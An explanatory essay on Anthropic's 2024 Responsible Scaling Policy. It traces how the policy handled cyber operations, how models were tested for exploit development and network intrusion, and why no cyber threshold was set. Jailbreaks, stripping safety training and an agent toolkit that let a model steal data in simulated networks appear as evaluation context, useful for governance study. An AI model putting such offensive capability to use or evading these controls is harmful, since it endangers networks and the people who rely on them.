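# The cyber operations entry in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy

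## What is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and how do its thresholds work?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public set of commitments about models that could contribute to a catastrophe. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it set thresholds for two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and AI that automates AI research. It listed cyber operations among the capabilities to investigate but set no threshold for them.

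The first version of the policy took effect in September 2023. Version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024 and retained the central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic credits the general design to METR, an AI safety non-profit. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and trace parts of California's, New York's and the European Union's AI laws to such frameworks.

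### Safeguards in levels

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, numbered sets of measures that grow stricter as models grow more capable. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) compares them to biosafety levels, the graded containment rules for labs that handle dangerous microbes. ASL-1 is for systems with very basic abilities, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was the baseline for every Anthropic model in October 2024, and ASL-3 was the next level.

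Each level has a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. The Deployment Standard addresses misuse by people with access to a model, including Anthropic's staff. The Security Standard addresses theft, especially of the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model without Anthropic's controls.

At ASL-2, the deployment measures are a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its refusals). ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security must protect the model's weights from most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies.

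Anthropic excluded two kinds of thief from the scope of ASL-3 security: state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks out of zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The Security Standard deals with hacking against Anthropic, while the cyber operations entry deals with hacking that Claude might do or assist.

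A Capability Threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model's existing protections are no longer enough. Each threshold has Required Safeguards, the ASL Standards that Anthropic must meet once a model reaches it. The 2023 version used "ASL" for both models and protections. Version 2.0 used it only for protections, which let Anthropic tie a safeguard to one dangerous ability without reclassifying the whole model. For example, a threshold might require stronger security but no change to deployment measures.

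### The two thresholds

The CBRN threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. It is based on uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person or group could do without it. Uplift can only be assessed for a specified person, alternative and time limit, and Anthropic defined all three in an appendix. The person has money and basic scientific training but no specialised expertise, the alternative is the online resources available in 2023, and the time limit is one year.

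The stated purpose of fixing the comparison at 2023 is to measure how much risk the current generation of models creates. If Anthropic instead compared each new model with whatever was online at its release, the baseline would include the previous year's chatbots, and many small increases in risk could add up to a large danger without any one of them looking serious.

The threshold still leaves room for judgement. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure exactly where to draw the line. It kept a confidential list of specific capabilities that would prompt stronger measures, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The wording is also inconsistent, since the main text requires the model to help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, whereas the appendix has "obtaining,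 producing, or deploying", under which help with a single stage would seem to count.

A model that crosses this threshold needs both ASL-3 Standards. Anthropic reasons that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of harm, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

For AI research there are two ways to cross. The first is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, judged by its performance on representative tasks. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic put into numbers. It looked at effective training compute, which is the computing power that goes into training adjusted for better methods, and estimated its average growth between 2018 and early 2024 from three factors:

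- growth in the raw computing power that developers used to train leading models: 4.2x a year
- more efficient algorithms: 2.8x a year
- improvements that developers add after the main training run: 3x a year

The gains compound to about 35x a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3). The threshold is two years of that progress within one year for the world's most capable model, which is 35 × 35 = 1,225x. Anthropic rounds this to about 1,000x. Both observed and projected increases count.

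The figure is uncertain because Anthropic took the first two factors from published research but estimated the third informally, and squaring the product magnifies any error in that estimate. If Anthropic had estimated 2x instead of 3x, the threshold would have been about 550x.

This threshold requires at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic expected to also need security that could withstand theft attempts by state-level attackers and a strong argument that the model was not pursuing its own goals, especially after a dramatic acceleration. It put off setting the exact requirements until models reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The checkpoint is an easy way to rule out the threshold, since a model that cannot do these tasks cannot replace a researcher. Once a model passed the checkpoint,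 Anthropic would test for the full threshold and reconsider whether other risks needed their own thresholds.

Anthropic (2026) records that version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, split the two AI research conditions into separate levels and added a second CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

### From a new model to a decision

Anthropic begins with a preliminary assessment of whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through comprehensive testing. A model qualifies if it shows a fourfold gain in Effective Compute on automated tests in risky domains, meaning that it performs as well as the older model would have with four times the training compute. It also qualifies if six months have passed, because better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software will have made even an unchanged model more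 useful in that time. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure those improvements directly. If neither condition holds, testing stops unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, orders a full assessment.

Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six after finding that the shorter schedule led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Its review of the first year had also found that one set of evaluations finished three days late.

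In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in the techniques that a moderately resourced group could use to improve it. Anthropic first sets out threat models, which describe who might cause the harm, by what route, and at which steps they would need the model's help. It must also argue that it has not overlooked a serious route. It then has to provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacks the dangerous skills, and check that any failure is due to the model and not to a badly built test.

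A model can also fail a test because testers did too little to draw out its abilities. Testers therefore have to assume that attackers may jailbreak the model or steal its weights. They test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability, and they allow for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. Anthropic admitted that some of its first-year evaluations fell short of this standard because they omitted basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step, or best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts. The company judged the resulting risk low, but it was assessing its own tests.

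The assessment ends with an informal forecast of how much the results might change before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish the whole process, including the decision, within about a month.

All of this goes into a Capability Report, the internal document in which Anthropic must make a positive case that the model is far enough below the thresholds. No fixed test score settles the question. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic relied on evaluations specified in advance. It gave them up because they could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the Board of Directors to approve each one. That seems reasonable, but it means an outsider cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold by comparing its score with a published limit. The outcome depends on whether the people who read the report find the argument good enough.

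If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are satisfied with the case that a model is below the threshold, it stays under ASL-2. If the case is not strong enough, Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed the threshold, even if nobody has shown that it has. Anthropic expected that this uncertainty might last for a substantial period. Anthropic must therefore show that a model is safe enough for its present safeguards, which is probably the strictest feature of the procedure.

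To upgrade a model to ASL-3, Anthropic must show in a second document, the Safeguards Report, that the new protections work. For deployment, for instance, red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) must show that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. Anthropic may give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions if other controls compensate. For security, it expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees on security work. At the same time, it must confirm that the model does not already need ASL-4, although in October 2024 it had not yet written the thresholds for that level.

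If the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending requests in one domain to a weaker model. If such measures were not possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to go beyond interim measures.

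Each step in this sequence depends on how far a model is from a named threshold. Cyber operations had no threshold, so it could not trigger the sequence.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, taking over from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish. The officer approves training and deployment decisions, receives reports of non-compliance and makes judgement calls where the policy is unclear. Both people who rule on a Capability Report are therefore senior insiders. Before deploying a model, they must share their decision and the report with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they don't need approval from either.

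Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who choose a growing share of its directors. By the time Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its stock-market listing, that share had become a majority. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

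The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy itself, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. Nobody outside the company has a vote. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to publish each new version before it took effect and to log what had changed. Anthropic also promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether its conclusions were right.

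The RSP is voluntary, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still calls it "our voluntary framework." A footnote in version 2.0 said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, and they report a dispute over how firm the promise to pause ever was. On training, at least, the main text said plainly that Anthropic would pause. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the language that implied a general promise to pause.

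Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from system cards, which Anthropic publishes with its models to describe their tests and safeguards. Version 2.0 used the older name, model cards, and made them part of the ASL-2 Deployment Standard. Anthropic also promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports when it deployed a model, with sensitive details removed. It keeps the full reports internal, except for what it chooses to share with outside experts and the Trust.

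## How did the policy treat cyber misuse before October 2024?

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic listed cyber threats alongside CBRN weapons as misuse risks. A model that made a catastrophic cyberattack substantially more likely would have needed ASL-3 protections. But Anthropic never specified in the policy how it would determine that a model had reached that point.

### Cyber in version 1.0

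Version 1.0 covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. This meant roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar figure probably matters more for cyber than for CBRN weapons, because an attack that shut down banks or factories could reach it without killing anyone. The bar is still very high, and a gang that used Claude to extort a few more hospitals would fall far below it despite doing serious harm.

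Anthropic expected catastrophic risk to come from two general sources, misuse and models acting autonomously against their designers' wishes, and a model could reach ASL-3 by either route. A model met the misuse criterion if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, by spreading abilities to more people, lowering costs or opening up new methods of attack. The baseline was what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. The wording was not specific to biology, so a model that was good enough at hacking would have met the criterion.

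Training a model to refuse harmful requests could not keep it below the ASL-3 threshold. Version 1.0 counted any ability that someone could bring out with extra training and tools costing less than 1% of the original training cost, and Anthropic thought an attacker could almost certainly remove safety training for less than that. Once a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place before training it further and ASL-3 deployment measures before releasing it.

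One of those deployment measures required testing by world-class experts, who had to be unable to get help that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse when they attacked the system with its safeguards on. Anthropic expected this testing to take many dozens of hours per topic, and the topics had to include at least extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity. The requirement applied regardless of why a model had reached ASL-3, so experts would still have tested a model for cyber misuse if it had qualified because of its knowledge of pathogens.

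The policy also mentioned cyber in its sketch of ASL-4, which Anthropic called an early guess. A model might belong at that level if AI had become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the case of cyber, security professionals discussing cybersecurity would mostly mean attacks that AI had assisted or carried out. This criterion would have been hard to apply in advance, because many of those attacks would already have happened by the time professionals talked that way.

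Version 1.0 had no way to measure any of this for cyber. Anthropic promised to fill the gap with a project that would take three steps in order, for both CBRN and cyber:

1. Threat models: work out who might attempt which kind of attack, on what targets, and with what likelihood and consequences.
2. Capabilities: decide which improvements in a model would raise that risk past an acceptable level.
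3. Evaluations: find measurable signs that a model has those capabilities or soon will.

Anthropic addressed biology first. For cyber, it wrote only that it expected to work with experts in the near future, before the risk became substantial. It also warned of fundamental disagreements at every step, including over which threat models were right and how much extra risk was meaningful.

Version 1.0 included two hacking exercises, a simple worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) and a basic SQL injection (an attack on a database), but as tests of autonomy rather than cyber misuse. They were among five placeholder tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. Anthropic intended the tasks to test whether a model could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and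 passing half the tasks met the autonomy threshold. The two hacking exercises were so elementary that a model could have passed both and still been far from able to cause a catastrophe by hacking. The policy itself contained no numerical test for cyber misuse.

### The cyber tests of 2024

Six months later, in March 2024, Anthropic published a cyber threshold in the *Claude 3 Model Card* rather than in the policy. The card covers three models, of which Opus was the largest. Anthropic tested Opus for biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities, using a version that refused fewer requests. It repeated the tests over several rounds as it got better at drawing out the model's abilities.

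The cyber tasks included capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The threshold was based on six classes of expert-level tasks, divided into vulnerability discovery and exploit development. In vulnerability discovery, Opus received code containing an advanced flaw and had to find and describe the flaw. In exploit development, it also had to write working code that exploited the flaw. Some of the code Opus received was deliberately hard to read.

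To reach the ASL-3 threshold, Opus had to succeed at least once in five attempts in at least two of the six classes. Security researchers also had to read the successful transcripts and judge that they showed the intuition of a professional in the field.

Anthropic judged that Opus had not passed, although it scored 30% on one of the discovery tasks, which is better than one in five if that figure is a success rate. The advisers were not concerned after reading the transcripts, because Opus had needed substantial hints and the task assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step of characterising the flaw. Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the evaluations. It tended to cycle through generic exploits and to misread code that the designers had made counterintuitive.

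A novice could not have supplied the hints, which is a good reason to think that Opus would not have turned a novice into a capable hacker. The hints are less reassuring about people who already have the skill. When testers described the structure of an exploit in detail, Anthropic found that Opus could often write a decent script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic also conceded that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the failures.

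It is also unclear how this threshold related to the catastrophes the policy addressed, which involved thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The tests measured whether a model could find and exploit flaws like a security researcher, and many security researchers could not cause harm on that scale. The model card has no threat model connecting the two, although version 1.0 of the policy put threat models first in the order of work. The threshold is best read as an early warning, which fits Anthropic's description of the tests as early indicators.

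Opus also took the autonomy tests and failed at least three of the five tasks. The card gives no separate results for the worm or SQL injection tasks. Anthropic ran automated detection of cyber-related and CBRN-related prompts on all the Claude 3 models it deployed. This was an ASL-2 measure and did not depend on any threshold.

When Anthropic published *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) in May, cyber was still one of the three domains it tested before release, along with CBRN and autonomy. Anthropic planned to publish "Red Line Capabilities", meaning abilities that would be too dangerous under ASL-2 safeguards. It also argued for setting test thresholds in advance because clear commitments make it harder for commercial pressure to loosen standards, though such thresholds might be somewhat crude or arbitrary. Anthropic reported that experts reasonably disagreed about how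 new capabilities might cause harm, even for CBRN weapons, where the threat models were relatively established.

The next published results gave less information. In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's effective compute had not increased enough to require the full evaluation, but Anthropic tested it anyway. According to the model card addendum, the cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Anthropic had set numerical "thresholds of concern" as conservative signs that a model was approaching ASL-3. If the model had exceeded one, a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the evaluation leads and outside experts would have decided whether to test further or strengthen the protections.

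Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Opus in the risky domains but stayed under every threshold. Anthropic published neither the cyber thresholds nor the cyber scores, so outsiders could not tell how close the model had come. Anthropic tested a model with its safety training intact and estimated how it would have done without refusals, acknowledging that this might understate the model's ability. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examined a near-final version before release. For autonomy, Anthropic now relied on ordinary software engineering tasks and no longer mentioned the two hacking exercises.

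*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an outside assessment posted on the website AI Lab Watch shortly before the policy changed, compares how the leading companies tested their models. In its view, Anthropic's use of InterCode-CTF, an open-source set of capture-the-flag tasks, seemed good. The company's vulnerability and exploit tests seemed reasonable, but Anthropic had published too little detail to assess them. These were quick judgements based on the companies' own reports. Overall, the post ranks Anthropic's testing about level with OpenAI's or slightly behind it, and behind Google DeepMind's. It judges that all three were doing poorly at setting thresholds and planning what to do when a model reached them.

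### Did the October 2024 revision weaken the commitment?

Under version 1.0, a model would have needed ASL-3 protections if Anthropic's experts had concluded that it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Version 2.0 dropped the general misuse trigger behind this requirement, and neither of the thresholds that replaced it covered cyber, so the same finding required no upgrade. Anthropic could still have added safeguards voluntarily, but it would have had to amend the policy to make them compulsory.

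Anthropic also dropped the red-teaming minimum in version 2.0. The new version required ASL-3 deployment safeguards to withstand attempts to misuse "the capability in question", meaning the one that had crossed its threshold, so they no longer had to withstand cyber misuse. Anthropic's accompanying notes describe the planned deployment safeguards as aimed particularly at CBRN misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, a precaution it took because of CBRN weapons. Under the 2023 wording, this step would also have required expert red-teaming for cyberattacks.

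How much was lost in practice is less clear, because the old trigger was so loose. The policy contained no cyber test, so Anthropic's staff would have decided what counted as a substantial increase in risk. The March 2024 threshold was more precise, but it was in a model card, so Anthropic could revise the cyber numbers whenever it liked. Changing the autonomy numbers meant amending the policy, which needed the Board's approval. By June, Anthropic had stopped publishing the cyber numbers. Version 2.0 improved on version 1.0 in one respect, since it described the cyber ability that worried Anthropic.

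Even so, a loose trigger required Anthropic to decide whether each new model had met it, and to act if so. A footnote in version 1.0 said that better defences, including cyber defences, might make a model less dangerous. Anthropic could therefore move a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 later, but the ASL-3 protections would apply until the evidence justified relaxing them. In version 2.0, Anthropic treated the possibility that defenders would benefit as a reason not to set a cyber threshold yet, so a model could stay at ASL-2 while Anthropic waited for evidence.

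*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that a company unable to define a dangerous level precisely should pick a lower one that forces it to reassess the risk. Anthropic did this for autonomy in version 2.0 by turning the old threshold into the software engineering checkpoint. It could have used its cyber thresholds from March or June in a similar way, but it set no cyber checkpoint.

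Anthropic explained the change to autonomy but not the change to cyber. The changelog in version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes, none of which mentions cyber. One covers the old autonomy threshold, which Anthropic had come to believe did not call for ASL-3. Another covers the move to safeguards for specific capabilities, and the loss of the misuse trigger follows from that.

The published score in the autonomy threshold had also drawn outside scrutiny. The AI Lab Watch post had complained that Anthropic was treating a 50% score as only a warning sign, although the policy seemed to make it sufficient for ASL-3, and that Anthropic should formally amend the policy if it wanted a higher bar. On 15 October, the day version 2.0 took effect, AI Lab Watch withdrew the complaint, having concluded that the old text was ambiguous and had not really committed Anthropic to this. The same dispute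 could not have arisen over cyber, because the policy set no cyber score.

A similar dispute followed over another promise from version 1.0, to define ASL-4 evaluations before training any ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of releasing Claude Opus 4 without meeting requirements it had promised. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic's version history page does not explicitly highlight the change to the ASL-4 commitment, but links to a marked-up PDF that discusses it. The new cyber entry appeared on the fourth page of version 2.0, but readers had to compare it with the 2023 text to notice that a trigger had been removed.

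## What did the October 2024 entry say, and why did it set no threshold?

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, sets out its thresholds in a table with one column for Capability Thresholds and another for Required Safeguards. A smaller table on the next page has the columns "Capabilities" and "Ongoing Assessment" and a single row, for cyber operations. The smaller table is in effect a watch list for abilities that needed significant investigation and might call for stronger protection than ASL-2, but for which Anthropic was not ready to set a threshold or matching safeguards.

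### The wording

The ability on the watch list is to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic gave three examples and left room for others:

- "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains". A chain uses several exploits in sequence, because one flaw rarely gives an attacker full control of a well-defended system.
- "developing complex malware", or malicious software.
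- "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions", in which an attacker moves from machine to machine inside an organisation without setting off alarms.

A model enhances an attack if human attackers do better with it than without it, which is the idea of uplift behind the CBRN threshold. It automates an attack if it does the work itself. A model could do one without the other. For example, it could save an expert team weeks of work but never complete an attack alone, or it could run crude attacks from start to finish but be no help to an expert.

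Anthropic's entry covered both helping people carry out cyberattacks and automating the attacks, which made it broader than SB 53, the AI law California passed a year later. Under SB 53, "catastrophic risk" covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. METR reproduces the relevant text of the law in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies.

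Anthropic did not define "significantly". It could mean a tenfold drop in the cost of an attack, a modest rise in the success rate, or the difference between someone who cannot attack at all and someone who can. Anthropic also did not specify how much of an attack a model would have to automate. An intrusion involves scouting the target, getting in, spreading, and doing the damage, and ordinary software has automated parts of that for decades.

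The word "destructive" is also unclear. Security specialists usually reserve it for attacks that wipe data or disable equipment, not theft or spying. The third example barely fits that meaning, since staying hidden matters most to spies. Perhaps Anthropic used the word loosely, for any seriously harmful attack, or had in mind an intruder who stays hidden to prepare for sabotage. A model that let a government steal secrets on a huge scale would count under the loose meaning but might not under the strict one.

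The word "sophisticated" seems to leave out simple attacks made in very large numbers, which account for much of cybercrime. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used phishing as their case study. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or money, and AI can make it more convincing and far more common without making it technically sophisticated. The researchers also argue that an attacker's skill has become a poor guide to how complex the attack will be, because AI can supply the missing expertise.

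Anthropic described the danger differently in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* of February 2025, four months after the policy took effect. Its main concern there was whether a model could help "unsophisticated non-state actors" substantially increase the scale of cyberattacks or the frequency of destructive ones. The two descriptions overlap, since a model might let an unskilled person run a sophisticated attack. However, a gang that used Claude to send ten times as much ordinary ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) would fit the system card's concern but probably not the policy's definition.

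### What the entry left out

The CBRN threshold specifies whom the model helps, what they could have done without it and how long they have. Anthropic specified none of these for cyber, and each choice would have affected which models met a threshold.

A cyber threshold depends partly on whom the model would be helping. In February 2025 Anthropic was thinking of unskilled criminals. Two months earlier, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had proposed a cyber threshold for models that dramatically improve the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme. It uses "tripwire" for roughly what Anthropic calls a Capability Threshold. A model that explains basic hacking clearly could make an unskilled criminal much more capable and do nothing for the state, while one that speeds up only the hardest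 work could do the reverse.

The baseline matters because hackers already have powerful free tools, such as Metasploit, a large collection of ready-made exploits. A model may help an attacker much more than a search engine does but add little to what Metasploit offers. The time limit also matters, because a motivated beginner can learn a lot about hacking in a year. A comparison over one year, the limit in the CBRN threshold, would therefore miss much of what a model adds. A large part of its value to an attacker may be speed, for instance in using a flaw before the software's maker fixes it.

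Unlike the CBRN threshold, a cyber threshold also needs to describe the target, because breaking into a bank is a very different task from breaking into a neglected server. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta later specified its target as a fully patched corporate network that requires more than a password to log in.

Finally, the entry has no measure, and Anthropic mentioned no confidential list of worrying abilities like the one it kept for CBRN weapons.

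Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, specified most of these missing details in a 2024 policy. One of its criteria is that a talented computer science undergraduate with malicious aims, three months and $1 million of computing power has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Another is that a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least ten times. Magic called its levels illustrative, and the numbers look somewhat arbitrary, but they still give testers a specific level to test for. Microsoft's 2025 policy is closer to Anthropic's wording. Its "High" level for cyber uses two of the same examples, zero-day exploit chains and complex malware, but applies them to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker.

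### A model that finds flaws but cannot break in

Suppose a model reliably finds zero-days in widely used software and writes working exploits for them, including exploit chains. But inside a company's network, it loses track of which machines it has reached, trips alarms and stops halfway. Does the model have the ability on the watch list?

It does if each of Anthropic's examples is enough by itself. The examples are joined by "or", and the model does exactly what the first one describes.

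A model that can find flaws may not qualify if the examples only illustrate the main phrase, which is about enhancing or automating attacks. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to choose a target, deliver the exploit, spread through the network and do the damage. Whether the model significantly enhances attacks depends on what was holding the attacker back. A state hacking unit with trained operators and a shortage of fresh exploits would gain a lot. A novice with the same exploits might get into a network and have no idea what to do next. So on this reading the answer depends on who the attacker is, which Anthropic had not specified.

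Anthropic's testers were closer to the stricter reading. In the Claude 3.7 system card, Anthropic treated tests on whole networks as the key indicators of catastrophic risk. It used tests on web applications, cryptography and vulnerable remote programs to help assess lesser harms such as ransomware. A model moved on to the hardest tests if it solved medium-difficulty challenges in three categories, which had to include networks and remote exploitation. The imaginary model would fail the network requirement, so it would reach the hardest tests only if cybersecurity experts judged it a significant advance for unsophisticated attackers.

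Other thresholds specify whether finding vulnerabilities is enough without exploiting them. One of Karnofsky's proposed tripwires is a dramatic acceleration in finding "and/or" exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities, so a model that only found them could cross it. A model can also meet OpenAI's 2025 threshold separately by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

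The example is plausible. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that Claude was getting better at finding and exploiting flaws in several kinds of software but still struggled to scout and attack a network without help.

### Persuasion, which did not make the list

In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic recognised "the potential risks of highly persuasive AI models" and said it was consulting experts, but it left persuasion off the watch list because it judged the subject too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Cyber operations had an intermediate status, because Anthropic understood them well enough to promise an investigation but not, in its view, to promise safeguards.

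Others were less hesitant about persuasion. In December 2024 Karnofsky sketched a tripwire based on cost-effectiveness, such as how many voters a campaign can sway per dollar. By late 2025 Google DeepMind had a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labelled exploratory.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the missing cyber threshold in a few sentences of version 2.0 and added to the explanation in the Claude 3.7 system card. It gave three reasons:

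- **Uncertainty.** The exact threshold and the safeguards it should require were "not clear at present".
- **Defence.** By the time models reached the ability, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar abilities.
- **Severity.** Cyber uplift could lead to risk, but in February 2025 Anthropic was uncertain whether that risk "crosses the catastrophic threshold in expectation".

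Anthropic based its choice of priorities on commissioned research reports, public research, expert forecasters, specialists in each field, internal discussions and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. It did not name any report or expert. It also cited these sources for the thresholds and the watch list together, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cyber specialists favoured a threshold, opposed one or disagreed.

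Anthropic may also have thought that dangerous cyber ability was further off than the other dangers, although it did not give this as a reason. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of its May 2024 post, *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, quoted an informal staff estimate of the chance that Claude 3 Opus would cross "Yellow Lines", test results at which Anthropic could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Given three more months of work on drawing out the model's abilities, staff put the chance at about 30% each for CBRN and autonomy and 5% for cyber. A contributor to the estimate replied that readers were taking the 30% figures too seriously, partly because the lines were likely to change.

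If Anthropic did think cyber could wait, the case for waiting soon weakened. In March 2025 Anthropic called 2024 a "zero to one" moment for cyber, because within a year Claude had gone from high-school to undergraduate level in capture-the-flag exercises. It still judged that its models fell short of posing substantially elevated risks to national security.

### Was it too early to write a threshold?

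OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published cyber thresholds when Anthropic revised its policy, and METR had noted in August 2024 that the policies it compared used thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's 2025 version applies to models that provide enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". So companies could write a threshold, but Google DeepMind's example does not show that anyone could write a good one. To apply it, a tester would have to estimate the expected harm, which Anthropic was unsure about.

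By January 2026, Jackson and colleagues could list seven other developers with cyber thresholds, while four acknowledged the risk without setting one. Their comparison listed Anthropic's risk level as "N/A". They were critical of the existing thresholds, many of which relied on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and had weak links to evidence. They want thresholds to be quantitative even where the numbers are uncertain, so that a developer can tell when it is getting close to one.

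Uncertainty alone does not explain why the entry set no threshold, because Anthropic had similar doubts about its CBRN threshold and set it anyway. Karnofsky points out that no company had explained how it arrived at any of its thresholds, and that no threat model for any danger had yet reached the stage of an in-depth public report. Anthropic also set a threshold for automated AI research despite uncertainty about the exact safeguards.

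A better argument is that cyber ability is unusually hard to measure. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, described existing cyber tests as often ad hoc, with no systematic analysis of attack phases. They work at Google DeepMind, which had a cyber threshold, so having one had not solved the measurement problem.

A model's result on a cyber evaluation can change from complete failure to success depending on the tools it is given. Claude 3.7 solved none of four custom network challenges. But when researchers gave it Incalmo, a set of tools that handles the low-level steps of an attack, it stole all the target data in two of three simulated networks, the largest with about 50 machines. Anthropic did not count this as a sign of immediate danger because the tools did not work outside those scenarios. That was reasonable,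 but somebody could build tools that did. Evaluators therefore have to decide which tools a realistic attacker would have.

The number of attempts matters too. Anthropic counted most challenges as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 tries. An attacker targeting a web application can often practise on a local copy, so one success in 30 may be enough. On a live network, the 29 failures would probably attract attention. The same score can therefore indicate a serious threat for one kind of attack and very little threat for another.

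Karnofsky accepts that measurement is hard but argues for setting thresholds anyway, because thorough research could take years and companies were building more powerful models without waiting for it. The paper pairs each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. A test that takes less work to run can then rule out danger if a model that fails it would also fail the limit eval. If a model passes the limit eval itself, there is no practical way left to show that it is safe, and the developer should act as though it may have crossed the threshold. Karnofsky calls the proposal a sketch and offers no firm conclusions. It included two cyber thresholds eight weeks after Anthropic had set none, which is notable because Karnofsky later led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

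Before the revision, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's review of the policy's first version, had recommended replacing the single category of misuse with separate thresholds for "biological misuse" and "cyber misuse." Version 2.0 set a biological threshold but not a cyber one.

When the new version appeared, its critics mostly had other concerns. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a detailed online critique, gives the cyber entry one sentence, but it applies a useful standard to the policy as a whole. This "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks, is whether the text would be strict enough if a sceptic's company adopted it. The cyber entry fails because a sceptic could investigate indefinitely and never have to add a safeguard.

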